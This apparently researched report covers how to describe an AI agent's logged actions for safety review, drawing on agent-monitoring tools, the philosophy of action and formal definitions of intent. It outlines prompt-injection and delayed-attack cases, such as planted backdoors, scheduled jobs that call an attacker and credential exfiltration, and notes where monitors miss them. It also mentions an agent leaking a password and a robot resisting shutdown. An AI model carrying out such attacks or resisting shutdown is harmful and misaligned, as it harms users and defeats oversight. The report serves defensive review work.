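# Describing AI agents' actions at several levels for safety review

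## From logged operations to described actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its tools may include a file reader, a command line, a web browser or a mail program. Because these tools act on real files and accounts, an agent's mistakes can delete data or reveal secrets, so companies and safety researchers record what agents do and review the records. Most entries in a record are very small events, and a reviewer has to work out from them what the agent did. The same events can usually be truthfully described in several ways. For example, "the agent read a file", "the agent prepared a report" and "the agent leaked a password" may all describe the same minute of work. The reviewer's choice of description affects how many actions the agent seems to have taken and whether any of them looks dangerous.

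### The agent loop and its record

Most agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The user types an instruction. The harness, which is the software around the model, adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder and permissions, and sends all of it to the model as one prompt. The model may first reason in text. Then it either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting a tool call.

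An agent can make hundreds of tool calls between receiving an instruction and replying. A coding agent's main product is the code it changes on the machine, so the reply is often a minor part of its output. Someone who reads only the closing message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", has read the agent's account of its work but hasn't seen the work itself.

The loop leaves traces in several places. The operating system can log operations, the smallest events in the record, such as a process starting, a program writing a file, or a network connection opening. The harness logs the tool calls with their arguments and results. The record also includes the final reply and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers.

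None of these layers is enough alone. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between an agent's stated purpose and its low-level operations a "semantic gap". In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a web page whose hidden instructions lead it to plant a backdoor. The harness's log records a script that ran successfully, and the operating system's log records a shell process that wrote to a file, neither of which would look suspicious.

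*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers using a delayed attack. An agent installs a scheduled job that opens a remote connection to an attacker every hour, and then the agent exits. Logging tools inside the agent's software record the request and the job's installation, but they miss everything the job does later because the operating system's scheduler starts it without the agent's involvement. System-level logging tools record the later process and its connection, and some can trace the files involved back to the agent, but they cannot identify which of the agent's exchanges with the model led to this activity.

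Joining the layers takes some inference. AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, links an operation to a model's response by three clues: the operation comes from a process that the agent started, it follows the response within a fraction of a second, or its arguments repeat text from the response. In one test, a hidden prompt made an agent send a system file of user accounts to an outside server, and AgentSight merged 521 logged events into 37. AgentLoupe instead gives every new prompt a number and attaches it to the processes, files and connections that follow from that prompt, so a file still carries the number when another program opens it later. In the scheduled-job attack, AgentLoupe used the number to trace the connection back to the original request through 165 raw log entries and five exchanges with the model.

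The evidence for both systems comes from a few case studies that their developers designed. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels spread too far or miss a link. They also leave a direct comparison with AgentSight on such delayed attacks to future work, so the claim that AgentSight fails on them is so far only an inference from its design.

Reviewers mostly work from a transcript, the stored record of what one agent did on one task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what the model's part of the transcript should contain: the prompts, outside information such as the text of web pages, the reasoning and planned actions, and the final actions and outputs. The paper would let developers redact personal data from incident reports if they are ready to give investigators a fuller version. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is a published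 file format for the same material. Each entry names its source (user, agent or system) and holds a message. An agent's entry can also hold reasoning, tool calls with arguments, and the "observation" that the tools returned. Harbor's worked example, a question about Alphabet's share price, has three entries: the question, a search with its result, and the answer.

Real transcripts often contain less than this. The reasoning field is optional in Harbor's format. Bolin explains that Codex receives its model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, and that it replaces the earlier history with a shorter substitute when a conversation grows too long. A reviewer who has only the latest prompt may therefore not see what the agent read at the start. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development for what agent logs should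 contain, makes recording the model's standing instructions and the messages to and from it opt-in, because they may contain sensitive information. A log with default settings can thus show that an agent ran, what it was called and how much text it processed, but omit its instructions and answers.

### Six levels of description

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes, the evaluation organisation METR and Princeton University, describes log analysis as turning unstructured records into structured data. Part of that work is choosing a level of description, which is how much of the record one description of an action covers. Six levels are useful for safety review: operation, tool call, step, episode, run and campaign. A description at a higher level covers more of the record, so it gives more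 context but usually less detail.

An operation is the smallest event a system records. A tool call is an agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments, and it may set off many operations. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent that has to find and fix a bug may read files, compile code and run tests, each of which triggers many system events. Describing tool calls instead of operations adds the agent's choice of tool and arguments, but leaves out any details that aren't in the arguments. For example, a call that runs a script doesn't show which files the script touched.

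A step is one tool call or reply, together with the result the agent gets back. The result is important for safety review because it shows what information the agent had when it made its next choice. Describing actions at this level loses little information, but log formats define steps differently. Harbor's format also treats the user's message as a step and allows several tool calls in one step, so step counts from different formats are not directly comparable.

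An episode is a series of steps that serve one subgoal, and logs do not mark where episodes begin or end. *AgentPProf* (2026), which presents a tool for profiling long agent sessions, notes that agent records have no stable task names and do not nest tasks within tasks. Its method cuts the record where the agent's responsibility changes, names the pieces, and repeats the procedure inside each piece until it reads as one coherent job. In one session, this produced a piece called "build deployment system", which contained two shorter pieces called "deploy branches" and "diagnose authentication".

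The number of episodes depends partly on who or what divides the record. *HISR* (2026), which concerns training agents with a separate reward for each segment of a task, prompts a language model to divide household tasks, with a preference for more segments and fewer turns in each. A prompt with the opposite preference would presumably produce fewer episodes from the same record. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an episode as starting when an intention becomes active and ending when the agent satisfies, suspends or drops it. This definition is natural but awkward for a safety reviewer, who has to assume something about the agent's intentions before asking about them. An episode description adds purpose but tends to omit whatever does not fit that purpose, so a label such as "compiled the report" would leave out a stray password.

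A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is everything one agent does on one task, from the instruction to the end. This level includes the instruction and the final reply, so a reviewer can compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. A reviewer can read a short run in full, but for a run of several hundred tool calls more or less has to rely on a summary, which leaves out some detail.

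A campaign is activity spread over several runs, users or agents that serves one purpose. Describing activity at this level adds repetition and connections between runs, and requires some identifier to link them. In a second test by Bao and colleagues, one session wrote a rule into a file of standing instructions that tied ordinary queries to a shell command. A later, independent session read the file and ran the command when its user made a normal request. The second run's record contains the odd command and the file that prompted it, but the session that planted the rule is in the first run's record.

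### Two formal definitions

Two security papers from 2026 define their unit of analysis formally, at opposite ends of this range. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and returns one of four verdicts before each action runs: allow, warn, block or review. It needs a unit that exists before anything has happened. An action is a tuple

a = (τ, κ, δ, π, ρ, σ, θ)

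where τ is the type, κ the name of the tool, δ a description in ordinary language, π the parameters, ρ the raw payload (the text of the command, say, or a web address), σ an optional session identifier and θ the time. The type comes from a list of eleven, among them reading a file, running a shell command, making a network request, accessing a credential, and "unknown".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, test agents on 496 security tasks in isolated containers with working tools, and they score what happened afterwards. Their unit is the run, an ordered sequence of events:

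Ψ = (ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ), with each ξᵢ a user query, a tool call, a tool result or an agent reply

To each tool call they attach what the container recorded while it ran: processes, changes to files, network traffic and other changes of state.

Yang's tuple describes a proposed action and has no field for its result or for the user's instruction. To compensate, Yang defines the evaluator to take the prior history along with the candidate action, and a component called RiskChain searches that history for seven known attack patterns. In one pattern, the agent reads a file of secrets, encodes it and posts it to a web address, and each call looks benign by itself. The sequence in AgentCanary includes the instruction, the results and the side effects, so an evaluator can check whether data left the container. However, the sequence is complete only after the run ends, which is too late to block anything.

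Neither definition has a field for the chain of thought. This is an odd gap in AgentCanary, because Li and colleagues want the sequence to support analysis of how the agent perceived a risk and what alternatives it considered. None of the four event types covers reasoning, so an evaluator has to infer it from replies and calls, unless the replies happen to include it.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A user tells an agent to compile the weekly report from the project notes and send it to the project's contact. The notes name the contact as Pat, who works for a supplier. They also contain, between two meeting summaries, the password for a server. Company policy forbids sending passwords outside the company. The operating system logs six operations:

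```
09:14:03  file read          notes/week40.txt
09:14:21  file created       report.txt
09:14:21  file written       report.txt, 3.9 KB
09:14:38  file read          report.txt
09:14:38  connection opened  mail.company.example
09:14:39  data sent          mail.company.example, 5.4 KB
```

The harness logs three tool calls for the same period. The first reads the notes. The second writes the report, and its arguments include the full text, with the password under the heading "Infrastructure". The third sends an email to Pat's address with report.txt attached. The agent then accurately replies that the weekly report is finished and that the project contact has it.

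| Level | What the agent did | Actions | Verdict from that description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read, created, wrote and read files; opened a connection; sent data | 6 | Routine: project files and the company's own mail server |
| Tool call | Read notes; wrote a report; emailed an attachment to a supplier | 3 | Worth a look: a password in a local file, and an outside address |
| Step | The same, with results, plus the final reply | 4 | More worrying: the agent had the password in view before it wrote |
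| Episode | Compiled the report; delivered it | 2 | Safe: both match the instruction |
| Run | Sent a supplier a password inside the weekly report | 1 | Harmful, and against policy |
| Campaign | Sent Pat passwords from five teams' notes, in five runs | 1 | Possible theft of credentials, with the user under suspicion |

The campaign row also requires assuming that the same user's account started four other runs that month, each on a different team's notes, and that each run's report to Pat included a password.

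Concern rises from operations to steps, disappears at the episode level, where the labels are tidy and match the request, and returns at the level of the run. Even a whole run can be described in more than one way. "Prepared and sent the weekly report" is just as true as the concerning description in the table, and a reviewer who works from summaries could easily receive it instead.

The formal definitions give different counts again. Under Yang's definition there are three actions, and each has a type field that takes a single category, so filling it in means choosing one description. Reading the notes could be recorded as reading a file or as accessing a credential, and the second choice would make a stricter verdict more likely. The email's tuple would hold Pat's address and the name of the attachment, but the password is in the earlier call that wrote the file, so a verdict on the email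 depends on the history. Under Li and colleagues' definition the run has eight events (one query, three calls, three results and one reply), with the six operations attached to the three calls.

### What happened, whether it was harmful, whether the agent meant it

A reviewer of this log has to determine what happened, whether it was harmful or out of scope, and whether the agent intended it. The agent's scope is what instructions or policy authorized it to do.

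The best evidence of what an action did is usually in the low-level parts of the record. The operations show that data went to the mail server, and the stored report shows that the password was in it. Li and colleagues likewise have evaluators check consequences against the state of the system rather than rely only on the agent's reply. Another organisation may hold some of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observes that the deploying company's logs may be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may reveal more about the impact of the tool itself. In the example, the mail provider could confirm that the message reached Pat.

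An action can be within an agent's scope and still cause harm. Sending Pat the report was within the agent's scope, but sending the password was not. If the user had told the agent to include the password, the agent would have followed the instruction but still broken company policy and done the same damage. A reviewer cannot determine scope or harm from the operations alone. Bao and colleagues note that a change to the file that holds a computer's scheduled jobs is benign or malicious only relative to the request behind it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) finds the same dependence in evaluations. The record of execution may be enough to explore what an agent can do, but to classify something as reward hacking (earning a score by a route that the task's designers did not want), a reviewer also needs the full instructions and constraints. To judge the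 report email, a reviewer needs to consider the instruction, the policy, the contents of the file and the address together.

Attributing intent to an agent requires evidence of what it thought it was doing. The same paper notes that intent often appears in the reasoning before any external action reflects it. Suppose the agent's reasoning had been either "cover every section of the notes" or "Pat will need the server login, so keep it in". The six operations and the harm would be the same in both cases, but only the second line suggests that the agent meant to pass the password on. Even then, it may have meant to help a colleague, without any thought of a leak. An act can be intentional under one description but not another, and definitions of intent for AI agents differ on what would establish it.

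The source of the goal also matters. One of AgentCanary's tasks looks nearly the same as the example. A user asks for a summary of an email about a holiday, but the email contains hidden instructions to read a file of bank credentials, look up recent transactions and send them to an outside address. An agent that complied would also have read a file and sent a message, but on a stranger's instructions. Li and colleagues score the safety of the outcome separately from the agent's awareness of the risk, because an agent may avoid harm without noticing an attack, or notice the attack and cause harm anyway. Awareness differs from intent but is evidence about it.

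The three questions may therefore need different levels of description. Effects show up in operations and tool results. To judge harm and scope, a reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions and policy, which usually takes the whole run. The evidence about intent may be a line of reasoning at one step, which a summary of the run would probably drop, or it may be a pattern across runs. An agent that includes a password in a report once could have done so by oversight, but that would be hard to believe if it happened five times in a month.

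## When several descriptions fit one action: the philosophy of action

In the report-email example's table of levels, the same minute of work counted as anywhere from one to six actions. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such cases have a correct count, and about when an act with delayed effects takes place. They were writing about people, and most of their examples start from a single bodily movement. Only some of their disagreements would change more than the phrasing of a reviewer's incident report.

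### The man at the pump

The debate began with an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle, which operates the pump and replenishes a house's water supply. The water is poisoned, so he also poisons the people who live there. Anscombe says he performs one action, not four, and Pfeifer quotes her answer at the start of his study of the dispute, *Actions and Other Events* (1989). In these circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, and it is also replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Each wider description depends on facts further from the arm, such as where the pipe runs and what is in the water.

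Philosophers say that an act is intentional only "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, whose single blow was intentional as striking a man but unintentional as striking his father. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) describes a cook who chops vegetables on a board that still has soap on it. He is making a salad and getting soap into it, but he intends only to make the salad.

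Anscombe picked out the intentional descriptions of an action by asking "Why?", in the sense that calls for the agent's reason. The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishes the water supply to poison the household. Each answer describes the same action more broadly, and each description gives a means to the next. As Pfeifer reports, Anscombe thought we could speak equally well of four intentions here or of one, the last in the series.

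The series of descriptions has an end. In the full example, the people in the house are political leaders, and the man hopes that their deaths will lead to a much better society. On Millgram's reading, he is poisoning the leaders and changing the government, but he isn't ushering in a utopia, because he has no working idea of how the deaths would bring one about.

Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care, since he was only doing his job of pumping. She held that this reply was not among the answers by which she had defined intentional action, and then asked whether people can determine their intentions just by what they say. Millgram takes her to find that idea absurd, since it would let anyone deflect a murder charge by announcing a more innocent purpose. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with an agent's closing message.

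### One event and the accordion effect

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, developed the one-action answer into a theory of events. In his best-known example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that these are four descriptions of one action. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain in *Action*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, why alerting the prowler still counts as something he did. The event is an action because it is intentional under at least one description, "flipping the switch", and it remains the same event when we describe it by its unintended effects. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

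To say that two descriptions pick out one event, one needs a criterion for when events are identical. Davidson proposed in 1969 that events are identical when they have exactly the same causes and the same effects:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ⇔ z caused y) and (x caused z ⇔ y caused z)

The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that the criterion is circular, because the causes and effects are themselves events, which we would first have to tell apart. Davidson accepted the criticism in a 1985 reply, which is included in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

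The prowler example relies on a feature of ordinary speech that the philosopher Joel Feinberg named the "accordion effect" in 1965. We can stretch the description of an action to include a consequence, or shrink it to leave the consequence out. If someone flipped a switch and this alarmed a prowler, we can say that he alerted the prowler. We can also say that he flipped the switch, or even that he moved his finger, and mention the prowler's alarm separately as a result. All of these descriptions are true, and the facts don't determine how much a description should include.

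A broader description of an action includes more of its consequences, but that doesn't mean the person intended them. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a 2004 seminar handout, gives the case of a man who flips a switch and sets his house on fire, though not intentionally. The choice of description can still matter a lot in an argument over blame. Pfeifer recalls a Canadian murder case in which a psychiatrist testified that the killer could have seen strangling the victim as an act of kindness, and the prosecutor answered that "the kindness was the killing".

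### Goldman's many acts

Alvin Goldman defended the opposite answer in his book *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). On his account, an act is the exemplifying of a property by an agent at a time. In the notation that Pfeifer borrows from Jaegwon Kim, who held a similar view, an act is a triple [x, P, t], and

[x, P, t] = [y, R, t′] if and only if x = y, P = R and t = t′

Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since people sometimes flip a switch without turning on a light. Someone who does both therefore performs two acts, even with a single finger movement.

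These acts are obviously connected, and Goldman owed an account of how. His answer was a relation he called generation, often called level-generation, which comes in four kinds:

- In causal generation, an act has an effect, and because of that effect the agent counts as having done something further. Flipping the switch makes the light go on, so it generates the act of turning on the light.
- In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another. A driver who extends an arm out of the car window thereby signals a turn.
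- In simple generation, the circumstances are enough, without any rule or further effect. If George has just jumped 6 feet, someone who jumps 6 feet 3 inches thereby outjumps George.
- In augmentation generation, the further act is the same kind of thing more fully described, as when running a mile generates running a mile at eight miles an hour.

Goldman drew the results as a tree, with a basic act such as moving a finger at the bottom and lines leading up to everything it generates. The tree can branch. In the example Pfeifer draws, Donald kills Alvin by shooting him, and by killing him Donald both takes revenge and does the right thing. He does neither of these by doing the other, so they sit on separate branches.

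### Can one act have different properties under different names?

Most of Goldman's case against the one-act view rests on Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. In *Action and Crime* (1994), Goldman uses it against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who had defended the one-act view for criminal law.

In one of Goldman's cases, Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep are a single act, then Ned's putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake up. That sounds false, because Dolly's falling asleep had nothing to do with Molly's waking.

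In another of Goldman's cases, John has been quarrelling with his wife when the phone rings, and he says "hello" very loudly. His tension helped to cause his saying "hello" loudly, but it didn't cause his saying "hello", which he would have done in any mood. Goldman also argued from the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. If these were the same act, "by" would hold in both directions, so on Goldman's view it must relate two acts.

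Moore replied to cases of the first kind that the awkward sentences are true but odd. He compared them to saying that the most discussed event of the decade caused more discussion than any other event, which sounds strange because it repeats itself. Goldman answered that "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake up" repeats nothing, so Moore needed another explanation of why it sounds wrong. Nor could Moore infer that the sentence is true from the identity of the acts, since that identity was the point in dispute. Goldman's answer seems fair.

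Defenders of the one-act view have a better reply to the loud "hello", which is that John's tension explains the greeting under the description "loud" but not under the description "greeting". Describing the same thing differently can make some true sentences false. For example, John may believe that Cicero was a Roman without believing that Tully was, although Cicero and Tully were the same man. *Act individuation and basic acts* discusses this kind of reply and doubts that it works for plain statements of cause and effect. The reply looks more promising for statements about why something happened.

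Pfeifer, who sides with Davidson, attacks the other two arguments from within Goldman's system. He sees no reason why "he signalled by raising his arm" and "he raised his arm by signalling" couldn't both be true on one occasion, in which case "by" could run in both directions. He also notes that, in Goldman's definition of causal generation, the generated act consists in the agent's causing the effect, so killing Alvin consists in causing Alvin's death. But pulling the trigger also caused Alvin's death, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes the two acts.

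Goldman's opponents complain that he recognises too many acts. Suppose John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek. Moore objected that the many-acts view turns this into several events, although Mary got only one kiss. Goldman replied that there is exactly one act of the type "kissing". The acts of kissing tenderly and kissing on the cheek belong to different types, so his view does not imply that John kissed Mary three times.

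Some accounts fall between counting one act and counting many. In *Actions and Events*, Beardsley (1975) counted acts as distinct when one causally generates the other, but not when they are related in any of Goldman's other three ways. In *Action Individuation*, Maher (2011) proposed telling actions apart by what licenses them and what they license.

### When does a killing happen?

Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies of the wound at midnight. If the shooting and the killing are the same action, Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died. Davidson illustrates the puzzle with a case from Homer, asking whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. In 1985, Davidson gave up his first solution and proposed another.

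Defenders of the one-act view usually start from the idea that calling something a killing describes it as the cause of a death. On this account the killing was over at noon, although nobody could have known it was a killing until midnight. Similarly, a house may be the birthplace of a president for decades before anyone can truthfully call it that. The defence is coherent, but it implies that Alvin's killing was complete while he was still alive, which many people find hard to believe.

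Treating the shooting and the killing as separate acts doesn't remove the difficulty. *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (Ulatowski, 2008) describes a version in which Smith shoots Jones, Smith dies three months later, and Jones dies six months after the shooting. If the killing is a separate act that lasts until Jones dies, Smith is still acting three months after his own death.

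Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet treated larger acts as wholes with smaller acts and events as parts. On this view, turning on a light includes the bulb's lighting up as well as flipping the switch, which in turn includes moving a finger. A killing begins with the movement of a finger and lasts until the victim dies, so Smith's own contribution can end early while the killing continues.

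The part-whole view also covers acts made up of separate steps, which the other two views mostly don't address. In one of Ginet's examples, dialling a telephone number consists in turning the dial for each digit in order. Ulatowski objects that Ginet doesn't explain which acts belong together. If Simpson cooks dinner on Monday and attends a conference two weeks later, nobody would call these parts of one larger act, because neither is a means to the other and they serve no common end. His example suggests that which acts belong together depends largely on the agent's purpose, which makes it hard to divide up a record before deciding what the agent was trying to do.

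### How people count in practice

Goldman wanted his theory to capture the ordinary idea of an act, and Ulatowski thought Davidson and Anscombe wanted this too. Goldman, Davidson and Anscombe had not asked ordinary people about it. Ulatowski gave 75 philosophy undergraduates at Weber State University one of two stories about Smith, whose job is to pump water to a house. In one story, Jones tells Smith that someone has poisoned the water. Smith answers that he only wants to earn his pay, and the occupants die. In the other, the occupants have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic. Smith is just as indifferent, and the occupants recover.

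The students then had to say whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants, or distinct from it. In the poison story, 61% said they were the same thing, while in the antibiotic story, 87% said they were distinct. The difference was statistically significant (χ² = 17.613, p < .001). Ulatowski again concludes in a later journal article that people count actions differently depending on the moral value of the outcome, so no single rule is likely to fit what everyone says.

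The result comes from one pair of stories and students at one university. A student who answered that pumping was "the same thing" as poisoning may also have meant only that it was just as bad, without having any view about how many acts Smith performed. Even a harmful outcome didn't produce agreement, since 39% of the students in the poison group gave the other answer.

Ulatowski modelled his stories on an experiment by Joshua Knobe, reported in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely to make money. Some read that the programme would harm the environment, and others that it would help. In both versions the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only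 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

Ulatowski also ran a pilot study on when an act takes place. Smith, a city councillor, votes in a closed session on whether to let minors buy handguns, and citizens learn of his vote a week later. Participants tended to agree that he offended the citizens when he voted (a mean rating of 5.0), but agreed much less that he excited them when he voted (2.75). The second result is weak evidence because Smith votes against the proposal in the "excited" story, but the statement that participants rated, as the dissertation prints it, says he voted for it. Some participants may have disagreed with the statement because of this error.

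The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied how people choose a level at which to describe their own actions. One of their questionnaires offers two descriptions for each of 25 activities. For example, making a list can be described as "getting organized" or "writing things down". In *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987) they argued that people tend to adopt the higher-level description when one is available, but describe the details when the action becomes hard to carry out. In one experiment by their group, people drank coffee from either a normal cup or an awkward one with a heavy base. Those with the awkward cup were more inclined to describe the mechanics of drinking.

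These studies concern people judging other people or themselves. This report gives no comparable result for professional reviewers of agent records, but the risk to them is clear. A reviewer who already knows that a password leaked may be quicker to treat the email and the leak as one act, and to call the leak intentional, than a reviewer who has the same log and no bad outcome. It would be sensible to have someone write down what the agent did before learning the outcome.

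### What the dispute changes in a review

Suppose that in the report-email example, Pat opens the attachment three days after it arrives. The agent's third tool call now fits at least four descriptions: the agent sent an email, sent it outside the company, disclosed a password to Pat, and broke company policy. In Goldman's terms, sending the email generates the other three acts. The generation is simple for sending it outside the company, because Pat works for a supplier; causal for the disclosure, because Pat reads the file; and conventional for the policy breach, because of the company's rule.

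| View | Acts in the third tool call | When the agent disclosed the password |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson | One, with four descriptions | When it sent the email |
| Goldman | Four, linked by generation | In a separate act, which may end later than the sending |
| Part-whole view | Several that overlap | Over three days, from sending to opening |

Most of this dispute makes no practical difference. If the reviewer lists all four descriptions, the log, the damage and the remedy are the same whether the descriptions name one act or four. Ginet called all of it merely verbal, and for this part of a review he seems to have been right. Even on the one-act view, reading the notes, writing the report and sending the email are separate events within the run, and "prepared and sent the weekly report" groups them by their purpose.

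One action can, however, count as several violations. Pfeifer quotes Beardsley on a newspaper report about a woman who had shot her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how each kind of possession could be a separate crime deserving its own punishment if the two were one act. The report email could likewise break one rule about passwords and another about confidential attachments. A company would record two violations if it counted broken rules, but one if it counted harmful emails. Counting broken rules could make an agent look twice as dangerous as another agent that did the same thing under a shorter rulebook.

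Goldman's answer about the kiss suggests that a reviewer can avoid the problem by keeping a separate count for each named type of action, such as disclosures of a password to an outsider. Both sides agree that there was one kissing, and they would also agree that the agent sent one email to Pat and disclosed one password. They disagree only about totals that mix types.

Timing needs similar care. If the company's rule forbids sending passwords, the agent broke it at 09:14, regardless of when Pat read the file. If the rule forbids giving outsiders access, the answer may depend on whether access began when the email arrived or when Pat opened the attachment. The gap between action and effect is wider for the scheduled job that Bao and colleagues studied, since the agent had exited before the job first connected to the attacker. A reviewer who dated the harmful act by that connection would place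 it after the agent had stopped running, when blocking a tool call could no longer have prevented it. Reviewers can solve this by recording when the agent acted and when each effect occurred, and saying which of those times the rule refers to.

The example of the loud "hello" applies here too. The user's request explains why the agent sent the report, but not why the report it sent had a password in it. To explain that, the reviewer has to look at what the agent did with the notes when it wrote the file. Maher's proposal would also separate sending the report from sending it with the password, since the instruction licensed only the first. On Davidson's view, these are two questions about one event, and on Goldman's, they concern two acts. On either view, an incident report that gives the user's request as the cause of "the action" explains only the harmless description, not the leak.

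## Definitions of intent for AI agents and the level they apply to

To decide whether the agent in the report-email example meant to leak the password, a reviewer needs a definition of intent that separates the effects the agent was trying to cause from side effects. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several such definitions, and the reviewer's answer can depend on which one they use.

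### Would the agent still have acted?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by the reasons for a choice. In its first, informal version, an agent that chose one action over another intended an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

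The full definition uses a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of causes with a variable for the agent's decision, chance variables for other events, and utility variables for how good the result is for the agent. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision stands for something the agent knows when it chooses. Background factors supply the randomness, and one complete assignment of values to them is a "setting". The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, given what it knows. A policy and a setting together determine every other variable.

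The diagram used to judge intent represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death, although he wanted his uncle dead.

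To test whether an agent that followed policy π intended an outcome, one goes through these steps:

1. Pick another policy, π̂, that the agent could have followed.
2. Pick a set of outcomes Y that includes the one in question, and a set of settings W in which the agent may have intended them.
3. Suppose that the agent follows π̂, but that in those settings Y still takes the values it would have had under π.
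4. Check whether the agent would then do at least as well, where U is its total utility and E the expected value:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held in W at its values under π]

5. Check that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would pass.

The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Keeping her money becomes just as good as giving it only when all three are in Y. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the last step removes this from Y because it adds nothing. The same step removes settings where the outcome comes about by luck. A video app may earn its reward when a user falls asleep with a film running, but the app didn't intend this if it could not have influenced it.

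### Goal, means and side effect in the report email

In the report-email example, the agent could have included the password for either of two reasons. A thorough agent would have wanted to "cover every section of the notes", while a helpful agent would have thought that "Pat will need the server login, so keep it in". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent gains 10 points if the report reaches Pat. The thorough agent gains 2 more if the report covers every section, and the helpful agent gains 2 more if Pat has the password. Both score 12 for the report they sent, and both would have scored 10 for a report without the password.

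If Pat were certain to get the password by another route, the shorter report would also be worth 12 to the helpful agent, so that agent intended Pat to have the password. The shorter report would still be worth 10 to the thorough agent, so that agent did not intend Pat to have it.

| Outcome | Thorough agent | Helpful agent |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches Pat | Goal | Goal |
| report.txt exists | Means | Means |
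| The report covers every section | Goal | Side effect |
| Pat has the password | Side effect | Goal |

Both agents intended to create report.txt, because each could have skipped creating it if a finished file had already been there. Means are important for safety because an agent can intend them without anyone asking for them. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intentionally gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives.

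A log doesn't contain an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that behaves optimally under every change that guarantees an outcome and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. In the report-email example, a reviewer could add to the notes that Pat already has the server login, rerun the task, and see whether the agent leaves the password out of the report.

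Ward and colleagues apply the idea to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin alone was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. It told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

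Another of their tests gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. The password test has the same weakness, since a line about Pat's login might draw the agent's attention to the password. A reviewer could check for this by adding a line that mentions the login without saying that Pat has it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related method that starts from the recorded run and generates similar scenarios until there is enough evidence to judge or the number of scenarios reaches a set limit.

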